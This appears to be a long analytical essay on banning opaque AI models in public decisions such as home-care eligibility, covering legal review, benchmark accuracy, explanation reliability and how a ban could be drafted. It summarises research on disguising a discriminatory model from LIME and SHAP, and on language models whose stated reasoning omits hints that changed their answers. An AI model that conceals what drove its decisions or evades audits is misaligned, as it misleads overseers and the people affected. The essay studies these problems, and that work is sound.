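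### When a court would need the network's internals

None of these decisions shows that a review body needs to see inside a neural network. *Ligue des droits humains* comes closest. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice worried that a program's opacity might make it impossible to learn why it had flagged a passenger. But the Court was interpreting a directive and did not have a complete record of an individual decision before it.

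A ruling would show that the law requires interpretable models only if it excluded simpler explanations for the authority's defeat. Suppose the home-care authority had archived everything, used a neutral prompt and put a named official in charge. Its refusal rate was higher for one ethnic group, but experts who reran the files with different names and addresses got inconclusive results. Suppose the court then set the refusal aside because nobody could identify what inside the model had produced it, and held that neither better testing nor a fresh decision by an official could cure the defect. The law would then require either an interpretable network or a simpler model. A judgment based on a missing prompt or a vendor's secrecy would not establish that requirement.

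Courts have a practical reason not to go so far. They usually deal with a defective decision by cancelling it and sending the case back. A judge who knows that the decision cannot stand can do this without knowing exactly what caused it. The home-care applicant could get a new decision on the corrected file without anyone learning how the network had treated the original file.

Courts are more likely to need an explanation of a decision in compensation claims. Someone who seeks damages for discrimination has to establish the ground on which the authority treated them worse, and a new decision does not settle that. Even then, a court can respond to opacity by shifting the burden of proof. In *Danfoss*, a Danish case from 1989, women at a company earned less than men on average, and employees could not tell how the pay system set their wages. The EU's Court of Justice held that the employer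 had to prove that the system did not discriminate, so the women did not have to show how it worked.

Under a rule like that, the authority would have more use for the network's internals than the applicant, because it would have to prove that ethnicity had no effect. Tracing cannot yet prove this. An authority that used a points score could show the court every input and weight, and would then have to defend only its choice of inputs and their effects. A court could therefore make opaque models risky to use for decisions about people without banning them or asking to see inside one.

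## How much accuracy a ban costs

Courts can review decisions made with interpretable or uninterpretable models, so the case for a ban depends partly on how many more wrong decisions public bodies would make without uninterpretable ones. Rudin thinks they would make few more with tabular data, but concedes that no interpretable model can replace a language model on free text.

### Data in columns

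Gradient-boosted trees were the dominant method for tabular data for about 20 years, according to *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Nature, 2025). A boosted model adds up hundreds of decision trees, each built to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, so nobody can follow how it reaches a prediction. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common methods on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

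The Nature paper presented a stronger opaque alternative, TabPFN, a foundation model for tables. Its developers train it once, on a vast number of artificial tables. A home-care authority would give it a table of past applicants and their outcomes, add the new application, and get a prediction in a single pass. The authority would have no formula to print, and adding last month's applicants to the table could change the prediction for an identical application. The Nature version handled up to 10,000 rows, and its successor *TabPFN-3* (2026) ran on tables of up to 100,000.

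Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a public leaderboard for such models. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. Some of them also helped to develop TabPFN, which they disclose. For yes-or-no outcomes they measure AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person who had the outcome than to a random person who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They then calculate each method's distance from the best one:

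improvability = (error − lowest error) / error

Improvability compares a method's error with the lowest error that any method achieved on the same dataset, so lower is better. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 − AUC. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on another foundation model for tables, reproduces the October 2026 leaderboard of 99 methods. EBM, the explainable boosting machine, is an additive model that also includes interactions between some pairs of inputs.

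| Method | Kind | Average improvability |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model for tables | 3.3% |
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model for tables | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model for tables | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 17.1% |
| EBM | Additive model | 20.6% |
| Linear | Fixed weight for each input | 33.8% |

EBM is not far behind boosted trees, which fits the finding of Kruschel and colleagues, but both now trail the foundation models. EBM's figure on the 2025 leaderboard was 14.4%. It has risen because competing models improved.

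These percentages can make a small difference look large. The next table gives the AUC that Erickson and colleagues reported in 2025 for six of the datasets.

| What the model predicts | Linear | EBM | Best opaque method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious trouble repaying consumer debt | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Default on home-equity credit lines | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Default on credit cards | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
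| Hospital readmission of diabetic patients | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.673 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.981 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

On the three credit datasets, the best opaque method ranks only two to four more pairs per thousand correctly. For consumer debt, the gap is about 0.002, and results varied by as much depending on which cases the researchers held back for testing. On the bankruptcy data, a gap of 0.017 amounts to an improvability of 47% because EBM had little error left to remove. Newer foundation models have probably widened some of these gaps.

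*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models struggle when an outcome depends on many facts in combination. A driver might accept a coffee coupon only when alone, in the morning and in no hurry. EBM can represent any two of these conditions acting together, but not all three. The widest gap in the table is on the coupon data, which comes from a 2017 paper on readable rules that Rudin co-wrote. Home care could have similar combinations, for instance if stairs are dangerous mainly for people who live alone and take medicine that makes them dizzy.

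Rudin's proposed ban applies where a readable model performs equally well, so the law would have to define "equally". TabArena also gives each method an Elo rating, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Kumo-Tabular leads EBM by 703 points, which implies that it would win on about 98% of datasets. But a win by 0.002 in AUC counts as much as a win by 0.045. If the law allowed an opaque model after any win, the ban would almost never apply. With a tolerance of 0.005, it would apply to the three credit datasets above but not to the other three.

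#### How readable the model has to be

The loss of accuracy also depends on which models count as readable. On the consumer-debt data, a ban that allowed EBM would lower the number of correctly ranked pairs by two in every thousand, compared with 26 if it allowed only linear formulas. The linear formula is the closest of these methods to the home-care points score, although a points score can recover some of the lost accuracy by grouping ages or incomes into bands.

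EBM may be less readable than its reputation suggests. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that its curves are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts the effect of each pair of inputs to a simple smooth shape. On six datasets it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those that, like EBM, include pairs. TabArena's EBM results come from averaging several fitted models, so a single model might be slightly less accurate.

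An authority can't easily tell in advance which readable method will suit its data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen such methods, including one that searches for the best possible small decision tree, on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method consistently beat the others. Their study included no opaque models, and TabArena includes no small trees, so neither shows how a rule list like those CORELS builds would compare with the latest foundation models.

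TabArena also has no data on welfare benefits, and its organisers excluded tasks that raised obvious ethical concerns. They tested every method on unchanged columns, so the results leave out the benefit Rudin saw in New York, where engineers who understood the model found errors in the data. They also excluded data that changes over time, but an authority always applies its model to people who applied later than those in the training data.

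### Outcomes that no model predicts well

The Fragile Families Challenge, held in 2017 with results published in 2020, tested how well any model could predict the course of people's lives. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Contestants used information collected up to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. According to *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), the organisers released the full records of 2,121 families for building models and held back 1,591 for the final test.

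*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts 160 submitted models, from conventional statistics to machine learning, all of which predicted poorly. The usual score was

R² = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the best models scored only about 0.2 on several outcomes, on a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average and 1 is perfect. At 0.2, a typical prediction is about 11% closer to the truth than the average would be. The organisers also found that a regression with four inputs did nearly as well as the best entries, so using only readable models would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

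The reasons for the poor results are less certain. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests that lives may be inherently unpredictable over six years, but also points to the many missing answers in the data. *Predictability of Complex Systems* emphasises shocks that happen after the data is collected. The organisers' sample for follow-up interviews included the families whose children's grades the best model had predicted least accurately. Newer research has not overturned the result. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) covered hundreds of life outcomes and again found poor predictions.

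A home-care authority forecasts over months rather than years, so its forecasts may be more accurate. But if even the best model barely predicts who will cope without help, a ban on opaque models sacrifices little accuracy, and the authority should ask whether it ought to be forecasting at all.

### Free text and open-ended judgment

Rudin's bird-recognition networks show that uninterpretable image models have some interpretable competitors. For free text, the alternative to a language model is usually a person, so a ban's effect on accuracy is the difference between the language model's accuracy and an official's.

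In medicine that difference can be large. King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) reported that Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of case records from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* noted that the physicians worked without references or colleagues, and that the cases were edited records rather than live patients. Even if references and colleagues had doubled the physicians' rate, the system's best result would still have been more than 40 percentage points higher, far more than replacing an additive model could plausibly gain on credit data. But case records leave out much of what happens in a clinic, such as patients forgetting or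 misdescribing their symptoms.

MAI-DxO coordinates several language models that imitate a panel of doctors, and no points score could replace it. But a hospital could gain much of the benefit without letting the system decide anything. A ban on opaque decisions would still allow the system to suggest a diagnosis that a physician then checks by ordering a test.

Likewise, an authority that used a language model only to find entries for a points score, and had an official check them, would lose only the information that doesn't fit the entries. It is hard to say how much that matters, because there are few comparable tests on benefits, tax or immigration files. The St. Louis study of homelessness services found that language models ranked households differently from the questionnaires in use, but this does not show which ranking was better.

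### What counts as a correct decision

The medical study could count errors because each case had an established diagnosis. No later test establishes whether a home-care applicant "can manage safely at home" in the sense the law intends. The authority could use later outcomes as evidence, but only for people it refused, since someone who received care may have avoided falls because of it.

Many agencies would therefore compare a model with past officials, and this can reward the worse model. Suppose officials wrongly decided 8% of past files. Model A learned to imitate them and agrees with them 97% of the time. Model B applies the policy correctly 97% of the time. If the mistakes fall independently, the results are:

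| | Agreement with officials | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97.0% | 89.5% |
| Model B | 89.5% | 97.0% |

Model B's agreement with past decisions is 0.97 × 0.92, for files that the model and the officials both get right, plus 0.03 × 0.08, for files that both get wrong. An authority that judged the models by this agreement would choose A and make several times as many mistakes as it would with B. If officials had been too harsh on applicants who needed interpreters, A would be too, and each resulting refusal would count as a success in the test.

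This affects readable and opaque models alike, but it can bias a comparison between them. A flexible model can learn officials' habits that a short points score doesn't include, so part of its lead in accuracy may come from copying their mistakes.

Appeal decisions are a better standard because each case has had a second review, but people who appeal are not typical of everyone refused. A panel of experienced assessors, working independently on a random sample, avoids that problem. The assessors will still disagree about some files, and where two careful readings of the policy are both lawful, neither model has made an error by following one of them. For those files, the authority should measure whether similar applicants get similar answers.

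### What one percentage point costs

If an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, a difference of one percentage point in wrong decisions affects 1,000 people. Defenders of a ban have to show that readability helps at least as many. It can do so if it helps people find mistakes and have them corrected:

errors left = decisions × error rate × (1 − share corrected)

Suppose an opaque model decides 100,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, and appeals correct a tenth of those errors. That leaves 4,500 wrong decisions. A readable model with a higher error rate can leave the same number if appeals correct a larger share of its errors.

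| Readable model's error rate | Wrong decisions before appeal | Share that appeals must correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 5,500 | 18% |
| 6% | 6,000 | 25% |
| 8% | 8,000 | 44% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 55% |

The first two rows look achievable if a refusal letter shows people exactly how the authority counted their points. The last would require more than half of all errors to be found, which is a lot to expect of people who are ill or caring for someone. AUC does not convert directly into an error rate, but the credit results suggest small differences like those in the first rows. The coupon data shows that larger ones are possible.

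The calculation favours readable models too much in one respect, because it assumes that appeals can correct every kind of mistake, and hardly anyone appeals against an award they should not have received. If half the errors are wrongful awards, a readable model with a 6% error rate would need to have 42% of its wrongful refusals corrected, not 25%. An authority that cares mainly about people left without help could reasonably ignore the wrongful awards and keep the 25% figure.

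Benchmark comparisons are unfair to readable models in another way, because they treat the file as correct and don't count mistakes like the missing hospital stay, which mislead both kinds of model. Suppose such mistakes decide 2,000 of 100,000 cases. If 60% of these applicants would get the mistake corrected after seeing the points table, but only 10% after reading the opaque model's letter, the readable model helps 1,000 more people, enough to offset a one-point gap in accuracy. Much of this advantage would disappear if the authority sent every applicant a summary of their file before deciding, as Huang and Grote's argument suggests.

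### A study that would settle it

An agency could estimate how much accuracy it would lose under a ban by running its best readable model and its best opaque one on the same 10,000 files from its past caseload. Where the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those files don't affect the difference in accuracy. An independent panel would need to review only the files on which the models disagree. If there were 800 of these and the panel sided with the opaque model on 450 and the readable one on 350, the opaque model would be ahead by 100 files, or one percentage point.

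The second stage would measure what happens after the decision. The agency would randomly assign new applicants to one model or the other, with the letter, explanation and right of appeal that normally come with that model. Both groups should get the same chance to check their files in advance, so that differences in file checking don't affect the comparison. After the time for appeals had passed, the panel would review a random sample of final decisions from each group without knowing which model had been used. It would need to interview applicants or visit them at home to catch mistakes in their files.

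Distinguishing a 5% rate of remaining errors from a 6% rate would take about 8,000 reviews in each group, which would be expensive but affordable for a national benefits agency. Detecting a larger gap would take far fewer reviews. For decisions that depend on free text, the agency should add a third group whose cases officials decide without a model, because officials would make those decisions under a ban.

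## Whether explanations of opaque models are true and useful to the person affected

An authority that uses an opaque model could make up for much of the model's opacity if its refusal letters helped people find mistakes as reliably as a points table does. For the letters to do that, each explanation would have to match what produced the decision, and the applicant would have to be able to use it. Researchers have mostly tested these two requirements separately.

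### A rigged model with innocent explanations

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that the owner of a model can deceive two of the most popular attribution methods. They took the records of 6,172 Florida defendants and built a model that rated every Black defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. Then they disguised it. LIME and SHAP alter a file many times and rerun the model, and many of the altered files don't resemble any real person's. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such files and used it to switch between two models:

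e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real file, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the racist model, and ψ is a harmless one that uses only a meaningless column added to the data. Real defendants got their results from f, while the explanation software mostly measured ψ.

LIME ranked the meaningless column first for every defendant in the test set. The trick moved race out of first place in SHAP's ranking in 84% of cases. SHAP was harder to fool because its shares have to add up to the whole output. When ψ used two meaningless columns instead of one, the trick worked on SHAP in only 67% of cases. The disguise also changed some results, as the version built to fool SHAP matched the racist model for only 91% of the test defendants.

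The experiment shows that a dishonest owner could disguise a racist model, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The disguise works only on files that look artificial, so a better check would be to take a real defendant's record and change only the race. The altered record would usually still look real, so the disguised system would apply the racist model and the result would change. Researchers have also looked for ways to repair the attribution methods, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

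### One decision, many explanations

An honest authority still has to choose a method, and the choice can change the reason in the letter. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six attribution methods to the same decisions. One of their measures is the overlap between two methods' lists of the k most important inputs:

feature agreement = number of inputs on both lists / k

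The comparison on the Florida data used each explanation method's top five of seven inputs. Any two such lists must share at least three inputs, so the overlap can't fall below 0.6, which makes the methods look more alike than they are. The order of the inputs is more revealing. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings ran in broadly opposite directions for some defendants. The methods agreed even less on text. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time.

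Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanations of the same decision disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate survey, in 86% of responses, people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite explanation method, or didn't know how to settle them.

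When LIME and SHAP disagree, that doesn't prove either explanation is false, because the methods measure different things. LIME measures how the model's output changes when the applicant's file is changed slightly, whereas SHAP compares the file with other people's. Agreement doesn't prove much either, because developers can control how much the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model to increase that agreement.

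Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, explain why this freedom matters in an appeal. An engineer who is debugging a model wants the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused a loan wants one the customer can't use against it. The bank doesn't have to lie, because there are so many defensible explanations to choose from:

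- On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, a common kind of opaque model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.
- A change of model can change the explanation even when the decision stays the same. Two models of diabetes data agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give quite different reasons for a prediction they shared.
- SHAP's shares depend on the people with whom it compares the applicant. In a simple example with two groups, comparing a person with their own group rather than with everyone shifted almost all the credit from one input to the other.

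The home-care authority could use the last of these without changing the model. If it compared the applicant only with people who live alone, living alone could not appear as a reason for the refusal.

Bordt and colleagues add that checking an explanation requires being able to query the model, and that anyone who can query it should test its decisions directly and ignore the owner's explanations. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave the owner any discretion has to forbid the opaque model. They acknowledge knowing of no research on whether interpretable models hold up better when their owners have something to hide.

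The argument is stronger against attribution than against counterfactuals. Rerunning the model can confirm that a second hospital stay would have changed the result, but it can't establish that mobility was responsible for 79% of the result. The model's owner can still choose which true counterfactual to send, so it matters who chooses which change to ask about.

Newer work extends these doubts to language models. In a position paper, Afroogh and colleagues propose that researchers stop trying to earn users' trust by explaining black boxes, and that qualified experts instead test a model's outputs against established knowledge and real results.

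### Reasons that language models write for themselves

Researchers usually test a model's explanation of its own answer by asking the same question twice, first without a hint and then with one that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions it. The caseworker's remark that an applicant "probably doesn't qualify" could work like such a hint.

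Young (2026) recounts the earlier results in *Lie to Me*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that suggested answers influenced models' outputs without appearing in their step-by-step reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

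Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and a language model used as a judge classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure, and Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints. A different way of scoring the same texts raised the overall figure to 82.6%, so none of these percentages is precise.

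The rate of disclosure in the reasoning also depended on the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. The last two are the most like the contents of a welfare file, such as a colleague's view or a note of an earlier refusal.

A rougher count based on keywords found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, the part an applicant would see. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. An authority that uses such a model should therefore archive the reasoning text, if the vendor supplies it, because the letter to the applicant may leave out information that the reasoning contains.

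The set-up in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) is even closer to that of a refusal letter, because researchers asked for the explanation only after the model had answered. Adding a sentence that attributed a wrong answer to an expert made four models give that answer more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. At most 1.8% of the explanations from three of the models attributed the answer to the expert, as did 6.4% of those from the fourth. Even if all of those explanations were for answers the sentence had changed, three models disclosed its influence in less than 3% of such cases, and the fourth did so in no more than 10%.

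| Test | Where researchers looked for the hint | How often it appeared when it had changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning before the answer | 25% |
| Anthropic, DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning before the answer | 39% |
| Young, 12 models | Reasoning before the answer | 39.7% to 89.9% |
| Young, 12 models (keyword count) | Final answer | About 29% |
| *What Would Falsify It?*, four models | Explanation requested afterwards | Under 3% on three models, at most 10% on the fourth |

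A model could score perfectly on these tests by attributing every answer to the hint, so researchers also need to count how often it does this when the hint made no difference. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) included that count. Without special training, the models it studied almost never attributed an answer to the hint. Training them to explain themselves better helped a model with 397 billion weights but not one with 8 billion. The researchers also showed the same transcripts to a version of Claude Opus and asked why the other model had answered as it did. In one setting, Opus attributed every answer to the hint, whether or not the hint had mattered. In another, it did so in about 90% of the cases where the hint had mattered and around 40% of those where it hadn't. Training only brought the large model up to Opus's standard.

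*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applied a similar test in October to eleven leading commercial models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, using 1,708 questions that contained a user's suggestion. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on cases where the suggestion mattered and cases where it didn't, so a model that always reports an influence scores 0.50, as does one that never does. Ten of the models scored above 0.50, but Gemini 3.8 Flash scored exactly 0.50, so a current model from a leading company can be no better than chance at reporting whether a suggestion influenced it.

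A convincing explanation is not necessarily reliable. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six models to judge which text a teenager had written, then revealed the right answer and asked them to explain the misjudgement. The model that described the bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

Nearly all of these tests use quiz questions with planted hints, and when a model fails to mention a hint, the reasons it gives may still be true. A home-care letter could correctly cite the single hospital stay and omit the caseworker's remark. The applicant would most want to challenge that remark, but couldn't tell from the letter that it had mattered.

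### Checking a reason against the file

Officials' written reasons are also imperfect, but appeal bodies routinely work with them because anyone can check a stated reason against the file and the policy. If a letter says the applicant had only one hospital stay, the applicant can check whether that is true and whether the policy makes hospital stays relevant, even if a model wrote the letter.

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects machine-written reasons merely because they are imperfect. It doesn't help with reasons the letter leaves out. If the caseworker's remark tipped the decision, the authority could still pass every check on the hospital stay. A tribunal could question an official about the remark, but if it put the same question to a language model, it would only get another explanation written by the model.

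### Which mistakes a counterfactual can reveal

Huang and Grote ask whether a counterfactual explanation would help with each ground on which people might contest a decision. When the record contains a mistake, the explanation helps only if it happens to concern the incorrect entry, so they prefer to show people their file.

A counterfactual explanation can be powerful evidence of discrimination, such as a statement that an applicant would have succeeded if they had been white. Other counterfactuals need much more support. Employers turned Kyle Behm down for low-skill service jobs after a personality test, and the useful counterfactual would be that he would have got an interview with a better test score. He would still have to show that the low score came from his bipolar disorder and that the disorder didn't affect his work.

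Software that looks for helpful advice is unlikely to produce evidence of discrimination, because advice has to concern things people can change, such as their savings, and discrimination usually concerns traits they can't, such as race or age. One counterfactual in a letter therefore can't serve both purposes. Discrimination can also depend on a combination of traits. A model might reject a Black woman who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or a Black man. Five protected characteristics can be changed in 31 combinations, and ten in 1,023.

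Counterfactuals can also show that a generally sound pattern doesn't fit a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would have rated lower on a different diet. Vegans often get too little iron, so the pattern is reasonable, but this person has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. In the home-care case, a letter might state that the applicant would have got more hours if they lived alone. An applicant whose spouse is too frail to help would know at once what to argue. Checking the file in advance would not have exposed this problem.

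It is difficult to give each person the right counterfactual, so Huang and Grote propose letting people ask for their own. The applicant could ask the model a limited number of questions, such as what it would have decided with a second hospital stay, without the caseworker's remark, or with a different surname. The authority could then no longer pick whichever explanation suits it. A review that Afroogh and colleagues cite gives the idea some support. It examined 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021 and found that interactive ones helped people understand a model the most but were the least common.

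The number of questions has to be limited because, with enough of them, people could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Many applicants also wouldn't know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows all their own habits but not which one is relevant. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers who know the law and the model to help applicants choose their questions.

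That would cost more in staff than in computing. If an applicant asked ten questions of a language model and the authority ran each version of the file 20 times to allow for chance, it would need about 220 runs, including 20 of the original. That is less than half of what SHAP uses by default for one explanation. With a points table, the applicant can work out the answers to all ten questions, and any others, by hand.

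### True reasons that don't help

Someone who is given a true reason for a refusal may fix the problem, reapply and be refused again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example based on American public housing rules. A family has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which bars it. The explanation from the model Gemma-4-12B cited only the assets. If the family brought its assets under the limit, it would be refused again because of the home.

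Arunkumar V counts an explanation of a refusal as useful only if changing the facts it cites, and nothing else, could turn the refusal into an approval. The explanation must therefore cite at least one fact from every separate reason for the refusal. If there are several reasons and they share no facts, an explanation that cites only one of them is not useful by this standard, even if it is accurate.

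The study tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, three from American benefits law and four from software that controls access to computer systems. Of 17,859 explanations that gave a complete and true reason, 37% would have left the person still refused after acting on them. When a refusal had several reasons, the strongest commercial models gave a useful explanation 92% to 99% of the time, and the smaller open models did so 23% to 70% of the time. The commercial models' average fell to 84% for refusals with four or more separate reasons.

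Those figures overstate how useful the explanations are, because an explanation counted as useful if it named the right facts, even if it didn't tell the person what to do about them. When 13 models wrote directly to the applicant and software made exactly the changes they recommended, the advice worked in only 8% to 56% of cases.

An authority can catch most of these failures, but only if it checks whether acting on the explanation would work. When GPT-6 Luna did this, it ranked a useful explanation above a useless one 97% of the time. Checks on whether the stated reasons were true did no better than chance at picking out the useless explanations. Asking the model that writes the letter to list every rule behind the refusal also helped, by 14 to 61 percentage points for the open models with the most room to improve.

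All of these refusals came from written rules that software could apply exactly, so a ban on opaque models would not have prevented the bad letters. But readable rules make the letters easier to fix, because the authority can compute every reason for a refusal and give the list to whatever writes the letter. Three small models given such lists wrote useful explanations 95% of the time on average. Nobody can compute such a list as directly for a large neural network. The study's closest test of that situation was withholding the rules from Gemma-4-31B, a strong open model, whose rate of useful explanations fell from 97% to 58%.

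Sometimes a refused applicant can do nothing to qualify. Under the three sets of benefit rules, between 45% and 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons rested on facts, such as citizenship, that the applicant couldn't reasonably change. Those are shares of all combinations of facts, not of real applicants. A letter to these applicants should say plainly that nothing they do will help, so that they don't spend months on a second application.

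### Whether everyone gets an equally good explanation

People may also get explanations of different quality for the same decision. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) had five models explain a decision already made in each of 80 scenarios about hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a sign of the person's identity, usually a name.

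The main result, that explanations differed on all eight measures, is weaker than it sounds. The study measured the absolute difference between two texts and tested whether it was above zero. Any two texts will differ a little in length or tone, so the test needed a baseline comparing explanations for two names from the same group.

The results that show which group received more are more informative. Explanations for Muslim applicants contained on average 1.55 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians. They were also about 14 words shorter, but that difference was not statistically significant. Women got explanations about 17 words longer than men's. Explanations did not differ significantly by race. The religious comparison is based on 40 pairs from only eight scenarios, and the study made 25 such comparisons, so one or two could look significant by chance. Software counted the reasons,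 and nobody rated the quality of the explanations.

The finding on religion is still worth following up, because someone who gets fewer reasons has fewer to dispute. An authority could test its own letters by swapping names in a few hundred files, using swaps between names from the same group as the control. It shouldn't assume that instructing the model will solve the problem. When Veldanda told two models to ignore personal characteristics or to treat everyone equally, the gaps in length and tone did not shrink significantly.

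### Explanations that discourage appeals

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with help from AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, explanations made people trust the process more and want to appeal less. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 when people were told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they were told how it had reached its recommendation. Much of the gain in trust came from feeling respected.

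Fewer appeals can be a good result if people who were correctly refused understand why and don't pursue a hopeless case. But a good explanation should also make people who were wrongly refused more likely to appeal, and the reported results don't separate strong cases from weak ones, or true explanations from false ones. If people respond mainly to the courtesy of being given an explanation, a fluent but false one might calm them just as well, and language models can produce those at almost no cost.

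The authority would have little reason to notice. In the earlier example, 30 of the 300 people wrongly refused each year appeal and win. If a reassuring letter persuaded six of the 30 not to appeal, six more people would go without care, while the authority recorded fewer complaints and higher satisfaction. The duty to explain exists partly so that people can find out when they have been wronged, and an explanation that calms them without being true defeats that purpose.

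### A test with planted mistakes

None of these studies measures whether an explanation helps people find real mistakes in decisions about them. An authority could test this by planting mistakes. It would recruit people who had applied for care before and give each one a refusal letter and a description of the applicant's true circumstances. Half the refusals would be correct. In the other half, the researchers would have removed a hospital stay from the file, made the model penalise an ethnic group, or added a misleading remark that changed the result. The researchers would know which refusals were wrong because they had planted the mistakes.

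The researchers would randomly assign participants different kinds of help. Some would get only a copy of the file, and others would also get the model's own reasons, a counterfactual, or ten questions and a case worker. One group would get a polite, well-written explanation that was false. The researchers would count how many participants with a wrong refusal identified the mistake, and how many with a correct refusal appealed anyway. They would need about 175 wrong refusals in each group to distinguish a 40% success rate from a 55% one.

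Before testing the letters on people, the authority could make the change each letter implies, run the case again, and discard the worst letters. The false explanation would then show how much of a letter's effect is reassurance. If it reduced appeals against wrong refusals as much as the true explanations did, a fall in appeals would not be evidence that the letters were working. To be fit for use in an appeal, an explanation should help people find clearly more of the planted mistakes than a copy of the file alone does.

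## Whether a ban can be written and enforced for general-purpose models

A legislature that wanted authorities to use only readable models when deciding home-care applications would have to define "readable", and no agreed definition exists. It would also have to decide how to treat models that their suppliers replace, and systems that influence a decision without formally making it.

### Where readable ends

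The easiest definition of "interpretable" to apply is a list of permitted techniques, such as points scores, rule lists and decision trees. But that list would allow a tree with 10,000 branches, which nobody can follow. A limit on length would exclude such trees, though any number is arbitrary. A limit of seven items would rule out Hoadley's credit scorecards.

Vendors could also evade a limit on length by selling, for example, a home-care score with three entries, one of which is a "frailty index" that a neural network calculates from the case notes. Applicants could add up their points and still not know why their index was 4. To prevent this, the definition has to cover every step from the file to the decision, but it would then also exclude a language model that only copies the number of hospital stays onto a form. Drafters could permit an opaque step if a person can check its output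 without the model. The number of hospital stays passes that test because a person can check it against discharge letters, but the frailty index fails.

Another option is to define readability by what readers can do. A regulator could give caseworkers 50 files and the model on paper, and call the model readable if they correctly work out at least 95% of its outputs by hand. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a related idea to measure language models' explanations of themselves. They reason that a faithful explanation should let an observer learn the model's criteria, and find that such explanations do help to predict its behaviour. Prediction is a lower standard than working out the result by hand, since someone who can predict a model's usual behaviour may still be wrong about a close case.

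American procurement officials have defined what makes a model open but not what makes it interpretable. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for federal agencies, has a new contract clause for language models. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause defines a "Fully Open Model" as one whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are all available for public inspection. A network with a trillion weights could meet that definition even if no one could explain how it produces its outputs.

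### When the supplier changes the model

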